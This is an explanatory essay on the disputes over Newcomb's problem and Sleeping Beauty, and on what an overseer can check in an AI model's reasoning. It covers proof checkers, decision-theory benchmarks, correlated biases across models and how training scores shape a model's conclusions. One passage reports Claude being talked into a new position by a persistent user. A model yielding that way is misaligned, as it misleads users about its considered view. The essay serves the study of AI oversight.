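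A comment on *Decision Theory Anti-realism* suggests that a right answer may still be found. Before modern chemistry, people had several ways of thinking about materials, each useful for something, and they might have concluded that none was best, but chemists then found one that was vastly better. Decision theory has already gained probability theory and game theory, so a similar discovery could lie ahead. Another commenter replied that the comparison works only if decision theory has an agreed purpose, as chemistry did in making useful materials. Most of the debate is about what is rational, not about what is useful for some stated goal.

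I think the hardest question for this view is how anyone could know the answer. The witness knows who the thief is because she saw him. A two-boxer can say only that the case for two-boxing seems clear to her on reflection, and a one-boxer can say the same about one-boxing. Even if one of them is right, she has no good explanation of why she could see the answer and the other couldn't.

### No fact of the matter

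*Decision Theory Anti-realism* compares the debate to an argument about the best programming language. The post lists eight ways to make precise the idea that one theory is better than another if its choices lead to better outcomes, and they don't all favour the same theory. For example, if we imagine a miracle that overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice, two-boxing does better, because the predictor didn't foresee the miracle. If we instead compare actual agents who more often choose as EDT recommends with those who more often choose as CDT does, EDT does better. We could also ask which programmers produce the most successful agents. The post argues that once someone has said exactly which comparison she means, there is nothing left to debate.

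People resist this conclusion because it feels obvious what it means for a choice to be better. The post's reply is a joke theory, "Floating Decision Theory", which recommends that a person who has fallen off the Empire State Building float gently to the ground. Floating would be better, but it isn't an option, so a theory gets no credit for recommending it. Newcomb's problem has a milder form of this trouble, because we have to treat the choice as open while assuming that the agent is predictable. One commenter replied that a decision theory is for choosing among the options one has, and that if floating were ever an option, one should take it. That seems right, and it weakens the joke, but the eight comparisons don't depend on the joke.

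In *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, Bales defends a more moderate view, on which it is indeterminate what is rationally permissible, and CDT and EDT are two ways of making the notion precise. The word "bald" is similar, since it clearly applies to some heads and clearly doesn't apply to others, but has no exact boundary. If this is right, whatever CDT and EDT agree on is true, including that it is irrational to pay $10 for nothing and that the alphabetical rule is a bad theory. But there would be no determinate answer to whether one may take both boxes.

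The agent still has to take one box or two. Learning that "rational" has two precise meanings doesn't help her, because she wasn't wondering about the word. An anti-realist can tell her to work out what she cares about and then choose, but in Newcomb's problem she already knows that she cares only about money, and that doesn't settle which option to take. On this view, she could pick either option without making a mistake, but it doesn't seem that way to most people who face the choice, even in imagination.

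### Different questions

The camps might also be answering different questions, one about what to do and the other about what kind of agent to be or to build. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* develops this idea in a way meant to appeal to both. It invites readers to make a "great commitment" now, before they meet any predictors, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to doing. Someone who has made this commitment will refuse to pay blackmailers, and she can still call her refusal irrational. Academic decision theorists would then study which choices are rational, and "commitment theorists" would study which irrational choices to commit to.

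This explains why causal decision theorists readily agree that one should become a one-boxer before the prediction, and accounts for some of the mutual incomprehension. But a commenter objected that it gives up too much. The commenter wants an account of rationality on which people should always do what is rational, and would settle for one that tells them to make themselves irrational only if no better account were available. Schmied, the post's author, also says that FDT's defenders aren't changing the subject, since they claim that the act itself is correct at the time of choosing, and Schmied agrees with them. Schmied's series *Decision theory and metaphysics* defends this claim on the basis of metaphysical commitments that Schmied argues are true.

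In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests another source of the difference. He thinks people on LessWrong tend to think "I am an algorithm", while most academic decision theorists haven't really considered this and think of themselves as physical objects. If so, the two groups disagree about who is choosing. The survey is some evidence against this, since 67% of the 18 decision theorists who answered a question about personal identity favoured the psychological view, on which a person's survival depends on her mind and not her body. But someone could hold that view and still deny that she makes the choices of a copy of her in another room.

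The main limit of the different-questions view is that it doesn't cover the oldest dispute, between causal and evidential decision theorists. Both want to know which act is rational for someone facing the boxes in Newcomb's problem, and they give opposite answers. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* deliberately sets that disagreement aside. The view works better for part of the Sleeping Beauty debate, because Schwarz's two figures for heads, 1/3 from Beauty's evidence and 1/2 from the best plan, are answers to different questions. Most halfers, however, think her evidence supports 1/2.

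### Are induction and logic any better off?

A realist can answer the anti-realist by pointing out that far more basic beliefs also lack a neutral defence. Induction, which expects the future to resemble the past, has an excellent record, but that record is a reason to trust induction only for someone who already does. A counter-inductivist expects the future to differ from the past. Her predictions have nearly always failed, and by her own rule that is a reason to expect them to succeed from now on. Logic has the same problem. Someone might accept "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "it is raining", but refuse to conclude that the street is wet. Any argument that could change her mind would have to use the step she rejects. If the lack of a neutral defence meant that there was no fact of the matter, there would be no fact about whether it is reasonable to expect the sun to rise.

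This seems to me a good reply to anyone who infers "no right answer" from "no neutral standard", but it doesn't put two-boxing or thirding on a par with induction. One difference is that nobody lives as a counter-inductivist. A person who expected bread to poison her because it had always fed her would soon be in trouble, and nobody can plan without expecting the future to resemble the past in some ways. People can live well without a view on Newcomb's problem, and a causal and an evidential decision theorist can run a business together for years without finding out that they disagree.

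The counter-inductivist can also see her own failures. She and the inductivist agree that the bread didn't poison anyone, even if they disagree about what to expect tomorrow. One-boxers and two-boxers don't even have that kind of disagreement, because neither side makes predictions that the other expects to fail.

Agreement among experts separates the cases less clearly. In the 2020 survey, 80% of philosophers accepted that there is an external world we can know about, but PhilPeople report that only 54% favoured classical logic, while 26% favoured a non-classical one. The dispute about logic looks like the one about decision theory, in that the rival theories agree on most everyday inferences and differ on unusual cases, such as "This sentence is false". So "logic has no neutral defence either" is a weaker comparison than it sounds if it refers to the choice between rival logics, because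 people disagree about that too.

The survey also found that 70% of philosophers think two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, while 19% deny it. This doesn't mean that both people can be right. A two-boxer who takes this view can keep her opinion without calling one-boxers unreasonable, but she can't claim to be as certain of it as she is that the sun will rise tomorrow. She can defend her view by saying that everyone has to start from something unproved, but a one-boxer can use the same defence.

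## What an overseer can check about a deliberation

When people can't settle a question by experiment, they may hope to settle it by thinking for longer. AI safety researchers have an idealized version of this hope called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The researcher Paul Christiano, who named it, imagines a person answering a question who can put smaller questions to perfect copies of himself. Each copy can consult further copies in the same way. If everyone works for an hour and consults ten copies, a tree with ten levels of copies contains about 11 billion hours of thought, or more than a million years.

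HCH might define the right answer to a hard question, such as which decision theory is correct. We could stipulate that the correct theory is whichever one HCH would endorse, then build an AI to predict that conclusion without anyone running the process. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* relies on a similar idea. An AI called Arthur does what a person called Hugh would rate highly, but Hugh only takes part in "a hypothetical rating process", so he can oversee many agents at once. Arthur does only what looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. One way to strengthen Hugh's judgment would be to give him a tree of copies to consult.

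In Newcomb's problem, the difficulty is that the copies all think alike. Suppose the person at the top of the tree is Irene, from Joyce's story, who leaves the $1,000 and ends up rich. She might ask a copy how much one-boxers and two-boxers take home. If Rachel, who takes the $1,000, were at the top, she might instead ask how much a one-boxer would have got from the same boxes by taking both. Either of them could ask what should count as doing well, but the copy answering would share her outlook. A million years of thought might produce an argument that persuades them both. If it doesn't, Irene's tree and Rachel's will define different right answers.

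### Two careful transcripts

Suppose an overseer asks two AI systems what to do in Newcomb's problem, with the usual prizes and a 99% accurate predictor. Each sends her a long transcript of its reasoning, which comes down to this:

| | One-boxing transcript | Two-boxing transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average winnings of people who make each choice | Winnings from each choice, given the same box contents |
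| Calculation | $990,000 for one box, $11,000 for both | $1,000 more for both, whether the opaque box is full or empty |
| Objection | The choice can't change what is in the box | One-boxers end up richer |
| Reply | The choice is still excellent evidence of what is in the box | One-boxers had full boxes and would have got even more by taking both |
| Final check | People who take this advice usually leave with $1,000,000 | Nobody who takes this advice could have got more from the boxes she faced |

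The overseer can check every line of both transcripts and find no mistake. If she had received only one, the final check might have impressed her, because the reasoner would seem to have tested its conclusion against results. But each reasoner used the measure it had started with, so its conclusion was bound to pass. She could ask both to defend their measures, but she would probably hear the arguments philosophers have exchanged since 1969. Every way of scoring a decision theory already presupposes a decision theory.

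### What a proof checker can do

Mathematical work is much easier for an overseer to check. Somebody writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a mathematician can rely on a proof from an AI she doesn't trust at all, as long as she makes sure that the formal theorem is the one she wanted.

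Someone could also formalize both transcripts. One theorem would be that one-boxing has the higher expected value if we weight outcomes by their probability conditional on the act. The other would be that two-boxing is worth $1,000 more if we use Lewis's formula, whatever the probability that the box is full. Lean would accept both theorems, and they don't contradict each other.

To prove that one-boxing is *rational*, the reasoner would have to add an axiom linking rationality to one of the two formulas. Lean would accept that proof too, but it can list the axioms a proof depends on, so the overseer would at least see where the disputed premise came in. She might miss it in a long transcript written in ordinary prose. Mathematicians also have to choose axioms, but most of them use the same ones, so they can usually argue about what follows without debating the choice. Causal and evidential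 decision theorists disagree about which axiom to adopt, even though they agree about what follows from each.

### Questions with agreed answers

In December 2024, Oesterheld and several co-authors released a dataset that separates the two kinds of question. It is now called DTBench and, according to Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, contains 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers. One might be about what CDT recommends when an agent plays a game against a copy of itself. A second expert checked every answer. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and don't count towards the score, so a causal and an evidential decision theorist could both get full marks.

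*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly, compared with the 40% expected from random guessing. An AI could therefore give an overseer good help in checking whether a transcript describes each theory correctly.

Some mistakes about Newcomb's problem are mistakes on every side's view. The author of *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* asked several models whether they would still take one box if the million were only $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, the conditional averages are now

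One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $991

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010

Unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time, EDT and FDT therefore recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. Grok and DeepSeek both worked out roughly these figures. DeepSeek switched to two boxes, while Grok stayed with one. The post's author considers Grok's answer more principled, but none of the three theories supports it, so an overseer could mark it wrong without choosing between them.

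### Consistency and objections

An overseer can also check whether a reasoner contradicts itself. Cooper and colleagues do this with the ACCoRD benchmark. For example, they might ask one copy of a model for the probability of A and another copy for the probability that A and B are both true. The second probability can't be higher than the first. An AI wrote nearly 14,000 such constraints, and the researchers checked and approved 567 of them for use in their index.

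Someone with no opinion about decision theory could spot the inconsistency in the answers of Kimi K2.6, a language model that came to favour CDT after training on prisoner's dilemmas against itself. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that before the training, the model never agreed in 20 runs that it is irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself. Afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this game, it never said yes, before or after the training, although most people on LessWrong recommend cooperating.

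Comparing verdicts without the reasons behind them is riskier. Taking one box and smoking despite the lesion may look inconsistent to an overseer who knows only standard EDT and CDT, but FDT recommends both. She needs to ask which principle the reasoner relies on and then check the verdicts against it. Passing this check doesn't show that the principle is right, because Lewis's halfer, who moves from 1/2 to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday, and the thirder, who moves from 1/3 to 1/2, both update consistently.

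It is harder to check whether a reasoner has answered the objections to its view. Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and a colleague announced a dataset for this purpose in *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* (2025). They think that in philosophy and similar fields, judging an argument in context is easier than judging the final conclusion. They collected positions and more than 1,000 critiques of them. Experts rated the critiques for strength, centrality, correctness, clarity, dead weight, focus on a single issue, and overall quality. Rating one critique took at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour.

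The team's later dataset, LMCA, contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. As Epoch AI explains, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' ratings. The experts don't fully agree with each other, so the creators think even an excellent judge would score only about 0.85.

Some of these criteria are fairly neutral in the dispute over Newcomb's problem. For example, one objection to two-boxing is that two-boxers end up poorer, and both camps can agree that this is true, clear and about a single issue. But an evidential decision theorist may rate the objection as very strong, while a causal decision theorist thinks Lewis answered it in 1981. An overseer can check that a transcript contains a fair statement of the objection and a reply to it rather than to an easier one. But her judgment of whether the reply succeeds depends partly on which side she is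 on.

Cooper rated nearly all the arguments in LMCA. For about 50 of them, four to six people gave independent ratings and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. Their agreement suggests that careful people can apply the criteria consistently. Similar ratings of the same arguments from convinced one-boxers and convinced two-boxers would be more informative for this dispute.

### When many runs agree

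An overseer can also ask the same question many times. Suppose one of the two answers to Newcomb's problem is right, she starts out thinking them equally likely, and each run finds the right answer 70% of the time. If ten independent runs all recommend taking one box, the odds that one-boxing is right are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that training has given all the runs the same bias, which decides the answer every time and is equally likely to favour either side. The probability of ten one-boxing answers is then

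If one-boxing is right: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7¹⁰ = 0.075

If two-boxing is right: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ = 0.050

The odds fall to 1.5 to 1. Adding more runs doesn't help:

| Runs, all recommending one box | Odds if the runs are independent | Odds with a 10% chance of a shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 13 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 4,800 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 23 million to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |

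After the first few runs, further agreement makes the overseer less confident, because unbiased reasoners who are right 70% of the time would have disagreed by now. The numbers are invented, but the worry is realistic. When the researchers who trained Kimi asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, each model named FDT in all 100 runs.

Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope, because the models learn from much of the same text. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight models chose the most promising next step for a piece of research. They often rejected the direction the research's authors had recommended, and the same preferences recurred across models. The models might have been right, but their agreement could equally reflect a taste they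 all acquired in training.

A better test would vary the starting point. A comment on *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing* proposes describing Newcomb-like problems in unfamiliar language to see whether models still reason the same way. An overseer could also show each reasoner the best case for the other side. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that a series of essays and some time spent going through the argument sometimes persuaded Claude, normally a thirder, to become a double-halfer with 55% confidence. This may show only that a persistent user can talk a model into a position.

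Agreement between reasoners would be more impressive if some had started out favouring CDT and others EDT, and all had read the same arguments. The experiment with Kimi suggests that researchers could produce both groups by training. They would still need to make sure that the groups didn't share some other bias that pushed them towards the same side.

### Do better reasoners know better?

Oesterheld and his co-authors found in 2024 that models that scored higher on their capability questions were more likely to favour one-boxing. The same was true of models that did better on general tests, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The pattern continued in newer models. Across developers, the correlation between scores on the capability questions and a preference for EDT over CDT is about 0.8.

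A one-boxer might take this as evidence, because the stronger models are right more often on questions we can check, so perhaps they are also right more often on questions we can't. The argument has some merit, but the capability questions mostly test whether a model knows what each theory implies, and a model that knows this perfectly may have no special insight into which theory is better.

Another possible explanation is that all models have the same bias towards EDT, and stronger models make fewer slips in applying it. Oesterheld et al. tested this on scenarios that had both kinds of question. A model's general ability still helped to predict its attitude after they controlled for how well it had understood the particular scenario, so slips don't fully explain the differences in attitude.

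Changes in training are harder to rule out. Among Anthropic's models, the correlation between ability and preference for EDT is 0.97, but the preference follows release date just as closely. Newer models also differ from older ones in their training text and in what their developers rewarded. Among OpenAI's models, the correlation is only 0.55, which is a little surprising if ability alone produces the preference.

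Kimi moved towards CDT after 70 steps of training, which shows that rewards can shift a model's decision theory without anyone giving it a better argument. The shift doesn't show that Kimi's earlier views were wrong, since one could also train a model to deny that Paris is in France.

The attitude score can also misidentify the theory a model favours. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives the example of a question about an AI assistant that notices a program will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. The model has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, although a follower of EDT could also think that no warning is necessary. The benchmark also contains few questions on which EDT and FDT give different answers, so models that seem to favour EDT may really favour FDT, as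 their answers to direct questions suggest.

### Using experts as the answer key

If a question has no agreed answer, researchers can still measure how often a model agrees with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, which experienced researchers scored from 1 to 5. Four people scored each group of proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Holding these discussions and keeping only the scores that the researchers felt strongly confident about raised the estimated rate of agreement from 53% to 68%.

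Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs. Tossing a coin for each pair would give a score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even this result is hard to distinguish from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

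Fable 5 got 98% on the decision theory questions with agreed answers. Being able to work out what each theory recommends evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment about research, or at least not judgment that resembles the experts'. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. People may eventually find out who was right about some of the proposals by carrying out the research.

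Nobody can do the same for one-boxing, since both sides agree on how much everyone will win. An answer key for Newcomb's problem would therefore depend on whom the researchers asked. Academic decision theorists would probably mark one-boxing wrong, while LessWrong readers would probably mark two-boxing wrong. To get reliable labels, the researchers might keep only questions on which both groups agree, but they would then have to leave Newcomb's problem out.

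### How a score can teach a decision theory

If the overseer also trains the reasoner, her scores can change what it concludes. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, analyses this for an agent that always chooses the act it expects to score highest. The overseer scores an act by estimating how good its outcome is. The agent needs a decision theory to predict its score, and the overseer may need one to calculate it. Which of these decision theories determines the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer can see.

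Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes and a 90% accurate predictor. Using conditional probabilities, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. If the overseer sees how much money the agent gets, she gives it that amount as its score. Once she has seen the money, she learns nothing more about the outcome from the agent's choice, so her decision theory doesn't affect the score. An agent that follows EDT takes one box because it expects a higher score if it does. An agent that follows CDT takes both because it expects this to add $1,000 to its score.

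Suppose the money goes somewhere the overseer can't see, so she has to base her score only on the agent's choice. If she uses EDT's formula, she gives 900,000 points for one box and 101,000 for both. The agent's choice causes its score, so even an agent that follows CDT takes one box. If she uses CDT's formula, she gives 1,000 more points for both boxes, and even an agent that follows EDT takes both.

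| Agent | Overseer | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | EDT | One box | One box |
| EDT | CDT | One box | Both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | Both boxes | One box |
| CDT | CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |

This creates a problem for a causal decision theorist who sees only the agent's choice. If the agent takes both boxes, she agrees with everyone else that the opaque box is probably empty, so her best estimate of the winnings is $101,000. If it takes one box, her best estimate is $900,000. If she uses these estimates as scores, the agent will learn to take one box, which she thinks is irrational. To train it to take both boxes, she has to give scores that differ from her estimates.

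Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to prevail should have her give the score before she sees any results. This will make the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If she looks at both the choice and its results, the designers need to make sure that she and the agent follow the same theory. The proof covers single decisions by an agent that already understands its situation, so it doesn't show which decision theory real training methods produce. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study that question in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* for algorithms that learn to estimate the value of each act.

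An overseer who grades philosophical transcripts sees the reasoning and the conclusion but no payoff. If she gives higher marks to conclusions that seem right to her, she will teach the reasoner her own decision theory, even if she only means to reward good thinking. She could avoid this by scoring only what she can check without taking a side, such as the arithmetic, the description of each theory and whether the reasoner states which measure of success it uses. The one-boxing and two-boxing transcripts would then get equal marks.

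That would stop her from adding her own bias, but it wouldn't remove one the reasoner already had. It also wouldn't protect the reasoner from other parts of its training. For example, Kimi's opinions about decision theory changed even though the researchers scored only its moves in a game.
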